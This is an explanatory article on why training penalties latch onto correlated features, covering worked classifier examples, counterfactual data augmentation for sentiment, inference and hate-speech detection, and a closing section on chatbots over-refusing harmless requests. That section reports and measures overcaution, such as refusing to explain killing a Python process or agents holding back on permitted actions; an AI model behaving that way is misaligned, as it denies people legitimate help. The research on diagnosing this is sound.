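# Making penalties attach to causes rather than correlates in machine learning

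## Why a penalty can teach the wrong feature

A penalty here is any training signal that marks an example as bad, such as a "bad" label on a comment, the losing side of a preference between two answers, a negative reward in a game, or a refusal that a chatbot's trainers supply as the target answer to a request. Such signals carry very little information. A label, for instance, is a single bit that applies to the whole example. A moderator may remove a comment because it contains a threat, but if the comment also contains swearing, runs to four lines and mentions a football club, the label is equally consistent with any of these being the reason.

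Ross (2018) retells a parable in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*. A father stands with his son on a motorway bridge and calls out each time a sports car passes. Ten minutes later the boy calls an old red Beetle a sports car, because every sports car so far has been red. Ross also cites a real case: a model of pneumonia risk learned that asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying. The records did show that pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, so more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed it.

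The causal feature is the property that earned the penalty, so changing it alone changes the verdict. A correlate accompanies the causal feature in training but has no effect on the verdict. On a forum that forbids threats and tolerates swearing, the threat is the causal feature and the swearing is a correlate. Researchers more often write "shortcut" or "spurious feature", but they have no agreed definition of these terms. Of the definitions that *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) collects, the closest to "correlate" is a feature whose link to the label is non-causal and so becomes unreliable once the process behind the data changes. A shifted test is a test set that deliberately removes or reverses the training link between causal feature and correlate. For the forum, it would contain polite threats and friendly swearing.

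### A worked example with two features

Take a classifier that receives two numbers for each comment. The number c is +1 if the comment contains a threat and −1 if it does not. The number r is +3 if the comment contains swearing and −3 if it does not. In the training data the two always agree. The classifier computes a score

s = w_c · c + w_r · r

and converts it into a probability that the comment deserves a penalty, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). Both weights start at zero.

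Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the prediction error times the weight's input. The error is the same for both weights, but the correlate's input is three times as large, so w_r moves three units for every unit w_c moves. For a harmless comment, both inputs are negative and the error has the opposite sign, so the update is the same. The weights therefore stay in the ratio 1:3 however long training lasts. Each contribution to the score is a weight times its input, so the contributions are in the ratio 1:9.

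With a step size of 1, the first step takes the weights to 0.5 and 1.5. A threat with swearing then scores 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, but a threat without swearing scores 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, so the real offence goes unpenalised. The table gives the probability of a penalty for each kind of comment after that step, and after one step from zero on data with equal numbers of all four kinds.

| Comment | Correct verdict | Trained on agreeing cases only | Trained on all four cases |
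|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, swearing | penalty | 99.3% | 62% |
| No threat, no swearing | no penalty | 0.7% | 38% |
| Threat, no swearing | penalty | 1.8% | 62% |
| Swearing, no threat | no penalty | 98.2% | 38% |

The first classifier makes no mistakes on new comments that resemble the training data. It gets everything wrong on a shifted test where the link is reversed, and half right on a shifted test where the link is removed.

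Several common remedies do not fix this. More data of the same kind pushes the weights in the same direction. A general penalty on large weights shrinks both by the same factor. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. It would make the two weights equal, but their contributions would still be 1:3 and the polite threat would still get through. Changing the starting weights makes no difference in the end either. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear rule can separate the two classes, plain gradient descent on a logistic loss tends to the direction with the largest margin. The margin is the gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. For the agreeing cases alone, the weights in that direction have a ratio of 1:3.

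Adding the two disagreeing cases with correct labels changes the outcome. If all four kinds of case are equally common and training starts from zero, the updates to w_r cancel, so it stays at zero, while further steps raise w_c and make the classifier more confident. If training starts from the bad weights, w_c = 0.5 and w_r = 1.5, one more step lowers w_r to about 0.04 and raises w_c to about 0.99.

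Real data rarely contains that many exceptions. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed almost the same four-point problem with unequal counts. The largest-margin rule still gives the correlate no weight, but gradient descent approaches that rule so slowly that the correlate's share of the score shrinks only like 1 / ln t, where t is training time. By their formula, if one comment in ten breaks the pattern, the correlate's contribution levels off near 1.1 while the causal contribution keeps growing. The polite threat is penalised once the causal contribution exceeds that level.

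The other repair needs no new comments. It adds a term λ · w_r² to the loss, which penalises reliance on swearing. With λ = 10 and small steps, w_r cannot exceed 0.075. This caps the correlate's contribution at 0.225, and the causal weight soon outgrows it. However, someone must know beforehand which input is the correlate. In a linear model, the weight is also the derivative of the score with respect to that input. Ross's method extends the idea to neural networks by penalising such derivatives wherever an annotator has marked an input as irrelevant.

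With only two features, the first repair looks easier than it is. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input predicted the label perfectly, 298 were noise, and the last was a correlate ten times as large as the first that agreed with the label 90% of the time, leaving roughly 100 exceptions. The model fitted every training example but scored below 40% on a test with the correlation reversed. It had used the correlate for the majority and memorised the exceptions by their noise. Exceptions steer a model away from the correlate only when memorising them is not the easier way to fit them, and a model with many inputs has many ways to memorise.

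### Why some features win

In the worked example, both features predict the label perfectly and differ only in scale. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. The researchers varied availability by making one feature larger or by applying nonlinear transformations that made it harder to extract. In their synthetic data, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut was right at most that often. When the shortcut was available enough, networks relied on it even where it was the worse predictor, and deeper networks did so more. An image network showed the same bias when availability was the number of pixels an object covered.

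Linear models showed little bias in those experiments, unlike in the example above, because the features in Hermann and colleagues' data sometimes disagreed. Those disagreements provided evidence about which feature to rely on. When the correlate always agrees with the causal feature, the data contain no such evidence, and the features' scales determine which one the model relies on.

Learning the wrong feature quickly makes the problem worse. After the single step in the example, the prediction error on an agreeing comment falls from 0.5 to 0.007, leaving hardly any signal for learning other features. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes this effect in neural networks. Once a network can predict examples using the feature it learns fastest, the gradient for the remaining features shrinks to almost nothing. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte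 and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this for a two-layer network, where the true rule combines two inputs and a third, simpler input merely correlates with the label. The network learns the simple input first and exponentially fast. When exceptions to the correlation are rare enough, its accuracy on them tends to zero, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the true rule if the correlate were absent. When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, the paper reports preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but doesn't forget the correlate.

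Researchers disagree about how far a better loss function could fix this. Puli and colleagues attribute the problem to the preference for large margins. They propose losses that push all examples towards the same margin, which in their linear task provably leaves only the perfect feature in use. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, find that the dominant feature can keep its influence even when training controls the margin. In their analysis, the imbalance in the data and the spread of examples within each group are together enough to produce the effect.

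### Learning from comparisons

Much feedback to language models and robots comes as comparisons: a person sees two answers or two behaviours and picks one. A reward model, which is a model trained to score answers or behaviour, turns these choices into numbers. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers,

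P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) over the recorded choices, where A is the answer the person preferred.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. For a linear reward model, learning from comparisons is therefore the same logistic problem as before, with the difference between two answers as the input. If the rejected answer always contains both the threat and the swearing and the preferred answer contains neither, the differences are 2 and 6, and the weights again grow in the ratio 1:3. A feature that both answers share cancels out, so the comparison doesn't change its weight. The comparison spreads the penalty over every feature that differs between the answers. Answers usually differ in many ways,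 including length, tone and formatting, and perhaps also in the fault that the rater noticed.

### Where to intervene, and how to check

To attach the penalty to the threat, one can change the data, the loss or the content of the feedback. Changing the data means breaking the correlation, by adding edited examples that go against the pattern, by building comparisons whose two sides differ in little else, or by varying the parts of a training environment that should not matter. Changing the loss means penalizing the learner for relying on the wrong input, as λ did above. The feedback can also include a reason along with the verdict, such as a moderator's note that the threat was the problem, or an explanation for each preference between two robot behaviours. That reason still has to reach the learner through the data or the loss.

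All of this aims to change which feature the learner relies on, which is different from improving its accuracy. Longer training on comments where threats and swearing agree makes the classifier more confident but leaves the contributions at 1:9, and an ordinary test set would not reveal the problem. The shifted test is meant to detect it. However, if that test reverses the link, a classifier that has merely learned to treat swearing as a sign of innocence would score 100%. Results for all four combinations of threat and swearing would expose such a classifier.

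Methods that add information to training, such as marked words or stated reasons, usually also add examples, training steps or an extra term in the loss. Any of these may by itself improve the score on a shifted test. To test for this, a control keeps those additions but scrambles the information, either by marking random words or by giving each example reasons that belong to another. If the gain remains, the information did not produce it.

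Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems shows how much such a control can reveal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 2024 model from Alibaba. Rewards for correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 29.1 points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, nearly three quarters as much. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little under random rewards or got worse, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition problems.

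The cause remains unsettled. Memorization may be part of it. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) instead proposes that the prompt already elicits useful behaviour and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison on newly generated calculation problems that the model could not have seen. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

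## Counterfactually edited film reviews and sentence pairs

If a dataset lacks cases like the polite threats and friendly swearing that corrected the classifier in the worked example, people can write them. In counterfactual data augmentation, an editor changes a copy of an existing example just enough to make a different label correct, then adds it to the training set beside the original to form a counterfactual pair. Whatever the editor left unchanged now occurs once under each label, so it stops predicting the label.

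Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tested the idea on two tasks. The first was sentiment analysis, in which a model decides whether an IMDb film review is positive or negative. Like a moderator's verdict, a sentiment label doesn't indicate which words led to it. The second was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). The sentence pairs came from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 pairs for which crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses.

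### What the editors did

The researchers recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and told them to make the edited text fit the new label, keep it coherent, and change nothing that didn't need changing. One editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8. Others put scare quotes around a compliment or inserted "predictable" before a noun.

The resulting review dataset has 1,707 originals for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing, each with one edited counterpart. For the sentence pairs, workers edited the premise alone and the hypothesis alone, once towards each of the other two labels, so each original gained four variants. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. That left 6,664 edited pairs for training, or about 8,300 with the originals. An edit took four or five minutes, and the whole study cost $10,778.

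The table gives the percentage of reviews that two kinds of model classified correctly. The SVM (support vector machine) is a linear classifier that works from word counts. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and the researchers trained it further on the reviews.

| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
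| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of them edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 edited | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The fair comparison is between the two training sets of 3,400 reviews. Replacing half the originals with edited reviews lowered the SVM's score by 1.4 points on ordinary reviews and raised it by 33 on edited ones. An SVM trained only on edited reviews did poorly on ordinary ones, because editing reverses the correlations. When an editor turns complaints about a horror film into praise, the word "horror" stays and now appears in a positive review. In the linear models, "horror" and "script" had counted heavily towards a negative label and "romantic" towards a positive one. With both versions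 in the training set, these words no longer predicted sentiment. The weights changed along with the score, which is direct evidence of redirection.

In the last row, where the edited reviews are a small minority, the SVM improved by 15 points on the edited test but stayed well below its score with equal shares. Naive Bayes, another simple word-count classifier, scored only 48.4%.

The edited test reviews came from the same pool of workers as the edited training reviews, so a model could also have scored better by learning how these people edit. BERT could tell original reviews from edited ones 77.3% of the time. Kaushik and his co-authors therefore tested the models on Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets as well. With 3,400 training reviews in each case, models trained on the augmented set did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon,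 from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter.

### A model that sees only the hypothesis

A well-known flaw in SNLI is that models can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone, because workers who had to write a contradiction tended to use words like "no" or "never". A small neural network given only the hypotheses classified 69% of the original test pairs correctly, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. When the researchers retrained it on the combined original and edited pairs, its accuracy fell to 44%.

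Part of that fall comes from having less data, since the first version had 500,000 training pairs and the second had 8,300. The same network scored 60.2% when trained on 8,300 unedited pairs, so the edits account for about 16 of the 25 points. The edits lower the score because three of the five versions of each pair share the same hypothesis but have three different labels.

A model without the premise has no causal feature to use, so its falling score shows only that the training set had stopped rewarding the correlate. BERT was given both sentences, so its results can show whether training redirected a model to the causal feature. On pairs with an edited premise, where the hypothesis alone is nearly useless, its accuracy was 44.6% after training on 8,300 unedited pairs and 64.6% after training on the combined set. Using the combined set lowered its accuracy on the original test by about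 four points. Training on 500,000 unedited pairs raised accuracy on the edited-premise pairs to only 54.3%.

### Why unedited words lose their weight

A follow-up by some of the same researchers offers a theory. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a linear model in which a hidden common cause z influences both a causal feature x₁ and a correlate x₂, while only x₁ affects the label y. If the learner measures x₁ exactly, linear regression gives x₂ a weight of zero. Trouble starts when the measurement is noisy, because x₂ then helps the learner to guess what x₁ really was. With every effect size and every other variance set to 1, and noise of variance v on x₁, their formulas reduce to

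weight of x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2v),  weight of x₂ = v / (3 + 2v).

Without noise, the weights on x₁ and the correlate are 1 and 0. At v = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as the noise grows they approach 0 and 0.5. The words of a review are recorded without error, but the researchers argue that a network trained on limited data learns their meaning only imprecisely, which has a similar effect. When an editor sets x₁ by hand, it no longer depends on z. The correlate then carries no information about x₁ or the label, and its weight returns to zero however noisy the measurement is.

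According to the theory, replacing the causal passages with random words should push a model towards correlates and hurt it most on unfamiliar kinds of text, where scrambling everything else should do comparatively little harm. An SVM trained on film reviews scored 87.8% on IMDb and 79.9% on Yelp. When the researchers scrambled the passages people had marked as the reasons for the label, it lost about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. When they scrambled the rest, it lost about 10 points on IMDb but gained 1.5 on Yelp. BERT showed a similar contrast on sentence pairs, although it lost a few points on unfamiliar data when the rest was scrambled. Scrambling passages picked out by a network's attention weights did not produce this pattern. Kaushik and colleagues call the match between their equations and real text speculative, but the experiment suggests that people had identified words that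 carry over from one kind of text to another.

### When the editors change one cause of two

The cancellation that removes "horror" applies to every feature that editors leave alone, including features that matter. This is the central objection in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021). Editors can flip the label of most texts in several ways. When two workers edited the same film review in the 2019 study, the positions they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average.

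Suppose a review has three features, each with a value of +1 or −1: the reviewer's overall opinion, the remarks about the plot, and the genre (+1 for romance, −1 for horror). The opinion and the plot remarks both affect the label. The opinion determines the label when the two conflict, and the plot remarks determine it when the review states no overall opinion (a value of 0). Genre is only correlated with the label. In the original reviews all three features agree, and the editors flip the label by changing only the opinion.

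| Review | Opinion | Plot | Genre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | +1 | +1 | positive |
| Edited copy | −1 | +1 | +1 | negative |
| Original | −1 | −1 | −1 | negative |
| Edited copy | +1 | −1 | −1 | positive |

Praise for the plot now occurs once under each label, as romance does. The same logistic classifier starts with all weights at zero and uses a step size of 1. After one step on the originals alone, all three features have a weight of 0.5. After one step on all four rows, the opinion has a weight of 0.5 and the other two features are still at zero, where they stay because their updates also cancel at every later step.

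On reviews that discuss only the plot, with genre unrelated to the verdict, the classifier trained on originals is right when plot and genre point to the same verdict and undecided when they don't. Its accuracy is 75% if it breaks ties at random. The augmented classifier gives all of these reviews a score of zero, so its accuracy is 50%. It has stopped using genre, as intended, but it has also stopped using plot, which is a causal feature.

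Joshi and He prove a general version for a linear model fitted by least squares. They assume that all features have equal variance and that the correlates are as strong in total as the causal features. They scale the causal features' average values in positive examples so that their squares sum to 1. If the edited features contribute less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77, of that total, the augmented model ends up further from the ideal one than a model trained without edits. The comparison uses test data in which the correlates are independent of the label.

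To see whether this happens with real text, they sorted the edited SNLI pairs by the kind of change. They then trained RoBERTa, a 2019 model that improved on BERT's pretraining, on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single kind. The baseline was trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. The table gives accuracy on four kinds of edited test pair, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Quantity changed | Negation changed |
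|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved results on insertions but hurt them on every other kind of edit in the table, by 14 points on negation. Results varied by up to five points between runs, so the smaller gaps mean little, but the drop on negation is too large to attribute to chance. Phrase replacement, a broad category that includes many of the other changes, transferred better. Training on one kind of edit doesn't always hurt performance on others. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the researchers swapped 683 of 9,427 training examples for edited ones. Models trained with word replacements beat the baseline on every kind of edit tested, including kinds absent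 from training.

### Edited pairs against more ordinary pairs

The 2019 study tested its sentiment models on other kinds of text, but its sentence-pair models only on SNLI and edited SNLI. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested sentence-pair models on other kinds of text in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained separate RoBERTa models on the 8,300 combined pairs, on five random samples of 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals that the workers had edited. They then tested all the models on MNLI, which uses the same task with premises from ten other sources.

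Training on the combined set worked better than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on unedited samples of equal size. Huang and colleagues suggest that lower variety may be the reason. The combined set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an unedited sample, because an edited copy mostly repeats its original. They see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data if editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one.

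This result differs from BERT's 20-point gain on edited premises because the two measure different things. The edited test pairs contain the same kinds of change as the edited training pairs, and Joshi and He also found that augmentation works in that case. MNLI involves many other causal features that the editors may never have changed. Consistent with this reading, accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He mixed more kinds of edit into a training set of fixed size. Edited data beat unedited data only below about 2,000 examples, because beyond that unedited pairs added variety faster than the edits did.

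The edits also strengthened the correlation between negation and contradiction, which they might have been expected to weaken. Workers who had to turn an entailment into a contradiction often inserted a negation, so contradictions became a larger share of the hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't". RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Huang and his colleagues had seen the same weakness on an existing test set that adds "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which changes no label. Training on the combined set gave worse results on that test than training on the 1,700 originals alone.

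Better pretraining may shrink the benefit further. In Joshi and He's comparison, edited data barely changed BERT's accuracy on MNLI (60.2% against 59.7%) and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Perhaps a better-pretrained model can learn causal features from ordinary examples where a weaker one would miss them. If so, current language models, which have had far more pretraining than either, should gain still less from such editing, though two models from 2018 and 2019 are thin evidence for that.

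### Sexism and hate speech

In content moderation the label is a penalty, and an error in either direction harms someone. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, trained BERT and a linear word-count model to detect sexism and hate speech. They replaced part of the original training data with edited posts, keeping the total the same. They measured macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each label and averages the two scores. For sexism, BERT's score fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on posts from the training source and rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on posts from elsewhere. For hate speech, it fell from 0.98 to 0.93 on posts from the training source and rose from 0.63 to 0.66 on posts from elsewhere.

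The linear model shows which words explain this. When it was trained without edited posts, its strongest signs of sexism included "football" and its strongest signs of hate speech included "wrong". Adding edited posts moved gendered words and slurs against particular groups up the list. Sen and colleagues describe this as a move from spurious features to core ones, which is mostly right. But a word like "women" is a doubtful sign of sexism, because people also use it in friendly posts and in reports of abuse.

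The editing may have caused this. One sexist post in the data is an objection to females commentating on sport, and its edited version is an objection to AI commentating on sport. The original was offensive because it combined a group with a put-down. The editor removed the group but kept the put-down, which then appeared under both labels, like the plot remarks in the example above. About 79% of the sexism edits changed a gendered word. The edits also went in only one direction, from sexist to harmless, so too few edited posts kept a gendered word and replaced the insult with a compliment to balance the data.

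Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, looked for the resulting false positives. One test consisted of real posts that mention gender (for sexism) or group identity (for hate speech). The other was HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short cases that includes many harmless uses of such words. These are BERT's error rates before and after the researchers brought edited posts into the training data:

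| Task and test | Harmless posts flagged | Offending posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
| Hate speech, real posts | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |

In three of the four rows, the classifier caught more offending posts but also penalised more harmless ones. For sexism on HateCheck, the two changes nearly cancelled out, and the average of the two error rates went from 44.5% to 45%. The model had only become more likely to flag posts, but its F1 score rose from 0.49 to 0.53, which would look like an improvement to someone who checked only F1.

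The last row is the exception, because both error rates fell there. The harmless cases that only the augmented model got right included friendly statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". The hate-speech editors had worked differently from the sexism editors. About 55% of their edits changed words that express positive or negative feeling, and only 23% changed a word for a group. Sen and colleagues suggest this is why the model learned to recognise friendly statements. When an edit reverses the attitude but keeps the group, the group's name appears under both labels, so the model gives less weight to the name and more to the attitude.

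Their comparison of different kinds of edits supports the same conclusion. On HateCheck, the BERT models trained only on edits to gendered or identity words had the highest false positive rates for both tasks. For hate speech, a mixture of edits reduced the rate without lowering F1. Anyone who rewrites harmful chatbot requests as harmless ones must also choose which part of the request to change.

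### Counterfactuals written by machines

If the problem is that hurried crowdworkers edit too narrowly, a text generator might produce more varied edits, but early attempts fell short. When Kaushik and colleagues used style-transfer programs to switch reviews between positive and negative, BERT trained on the results scored 4.9 to 21.5 points lower on Amazon reviews than BERT trained on human edits.

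*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that edits be minimal. Its method first picks out the phrases that name what a sentence is about, such as "movie" or "plot devices". A version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, further trained only on text of the opposite sentiment, then writes a new sentence. A search procedure steers it towards sentences that contain the chosen phrases. In one example, the method turned a sentence in which a gamer can't wait to buy a title for the PS2 into one in which the gamer can't recommend it for that console.

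The researchers fixed each training set at 8,173 items. They compared a set without counterfactuals with sets that contained 2,203 of them, and averaged RoBERTa's accuracy over 30 runs. The machine-written column uses the version of the method that keeps the longest neutral opening of the original sentence.

| Test | No counterfactuals | Machine-written | Human-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews edited by experts | 86.9 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
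| Amazon | 90.4 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Twitter | 77.9 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| Yelp | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.5 |

The machine-written sentences produced about half of the human edits' gain on expert-edited reviews and all of it on Amazon reviews. Outside film reviews, neither added more than two and a half points. In 2019 BERT, a weaker model, had gained five points on Amazon reviews with less than half as much training data, so the smaller gains here fit Joshi and He's finding that edits help most when data are scarce.

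A control in the same paper helps to separate the effect of pairing from the effect of extra text. Without the required phrases, the generator still produced sentences of the opposite sentiment, but they had little to do with the originals. Training on them gave clearly worse results on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews. Resemblance to the original therefore mattered, even if the most useful sentences resembled it less closely than a minimal edit would. A hand check found that only about half of the sentences from the version in the table had changed sentiment, so many of them entered the training set with a doubtful label. Howard and colleagues conclude that the sentences can't serve as test data without human checking. The doubtful labels also make it hard to attribute the whole gain to a better link between label and cause, and some of it may come from the greater variety of wording.

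Sentiment suits this method because it affects a whole sentence. In natural language inference, the label depends on how two sentences relate. For this task, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) use a classifier in *AutoCAD* to select which words to change. They train it on the original data, compute which words its output is most sensitive to, and use a second model, Google's T5, to rewrite those words to fit a new label. They then discard any rewrite that the classifier does not assign the intended label. They report consistent gains on unfamiliar data, comparable to or better than those from human edits.

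This method is weak because the classifier has learned from the same correlates that the edits are supposed to remove. If it treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, it may select "not" for rewriting and then accept the result. The researchers try to limit this by using only examples that the classifier labels correctly, but it can label an example correctly because of a correlate. The words it chose agreed only moderately with the words that people had marked as reasons (an F1 score of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement).

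## Language models that refuse harmless requests

Developers teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples of such requests paired with refusals. If the training penalizes the wording of these requests instead of their harm, the model will also refuse harmless requests that use the same words, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, it may refuse to answer "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program.

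Benchmarks for over-refusal are shifted tests, because they keep the alarming words and remove the harm. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use five of them:

| Benchmark | Harmless prompts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | written by hand, checked by experts |
| OKTest | 300 | written by GPT-4 around alarming words, reviewed by people |
| CoCoNot | 379 | hand-written seeds expanded by GPT-4, checked by models and people |
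| OR-Bench (hard subset) | 1,319 | written by the model Mixtral, checked by several models |
| PHTest | 3,269 | written by an automatic generator, checked by GPT-4 |

A low refusal rate on such prompts means little by itself, since a model that refuses nothing would score perfectly. *RefusalBench* (2026), which measures refusals of biological research prompts, therefore includes 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Eight of 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and all four from Anthropic, refused these at least 95% of the time. Seven others refused them only 9% to 73% of the time. If one of those seven rarely refuses research prompts, the reason may be that it rarely refuses anything.

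Over-refusal also affects models that act as agents. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) asks models to decide whether an agent should go ahead with an action. The models held back in 28.1% of the cases where the agent should have gone ahead, but approved only 1.0% of the actions it should not have taken. About half of the 106 scenarios target unnecessary caution, so the 28.1% figure probably overstates how often models are too cautious in everyday use.

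### How a refusal spreads

Suppose someone asks for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. The deception is the reason to refuse. But the request also includes harmless cues, such as the phrase "Can you help me", the plan to create a video and the wish to have a product endorsed. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls such cues "refusal triggers" when a model has learned to refuse in response to them.

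To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request so that only those remained. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for ways to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely". They then gave each rewrite to GPT-4o and tried again if it declined to answer.

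GPT-4o also paraphrased each rewrite at three levels. Level 1 keeps every person, object and action and changes only the wording. Level 2 may drop one of these elements, and level 3 may drop any number. At level 3, the filing cabinet request becomes only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The training loss has two parts:

L = α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(benign request, helpful answer)

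Here ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the target answer, and α sets the balance between the parts. With α = 1, the model trains only on refusals. The researchers started from Llama3-Uncensored, a version of Meta's 2024 model that someone had modified to refuse very few requests. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests the model refused.

| Request | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
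|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewrite | 3.63 | 100.00 | 71.37 |
| Level 1 | 3.23 | 100.00 | 70.56 |
| Level 2 | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 |
| Level 3 | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

The 100% figure is limited evidence because a model trained only on refusals can fit its training data perfectly by refusing everything, whichever words it has learned to react to. The results for α = 0.2 are better evidence because that training also rewarded helpful answers. The refusal rate was 26 percentage points lower for level 3 requests than for the original rewrites, although the model had treated the two almost alike before training. The gap was larger for Llama 2, an older Meta model, which refused 66.94% of the rewrites and 31.73% of the level 3 requests. However, it had refused 22% and 3% of them before training, so training did not create all of that difference.

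Lu and colleagues give a more general account of the spread, which the classifier for threats and swearing can illustrate. One training step on a comment changes the score of any other comment by the step size times the prediction error times the dot product of the two comments' inputs. If the classifier starts with zero weights and takes a step of size 1 on a threat with swearing, whose inputs are 1 and 3, the prediction error is 0.5 and the comment's own score rises by 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 5. The score of friendly swearing rises by 0.5 × (−1 + 9) = 4, and the score of a polite threat falls by 4. The penalty spreads to comments with similar inputs, and swearing contributes most to the similarity here because its input is larger.

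For a language model, the corresponding approximation is

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

The left side is the change in the log-probability of giving response y to request x′ after a training step of size η on request x. G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the model's raw outputs, and A converts changes in those outputs into changes in log-probability. K replaces the dot product and equals J(x′)J(x)ᵀ, where J(x) holds the derivatives of the raw outputs for x with respect to the model's parameters. K is therefore large for two requests if training would adjust the same parameters in similar ways for both.

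The researchers estimated K for the first token of the response (roughly, its first word). They used 25 harmful and 25 harmless prompts from XSTest and 25 ordinary prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers. The similarity between the harmful and harmless XSTest prompts stayed high throughout refusal training. Refusals of both kinds of prompt also rose together. Partway through training, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had about a 10% probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form.

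The rise in refusals is essential to this evidence because the researchers measure similarity by the overall size of K, ignoring its sign. In the example above, friendly swearing and the polite threat would count as equally similar to the penalised comment, even though their scores move in opposite directions.

### Training the model to answer the harmless version

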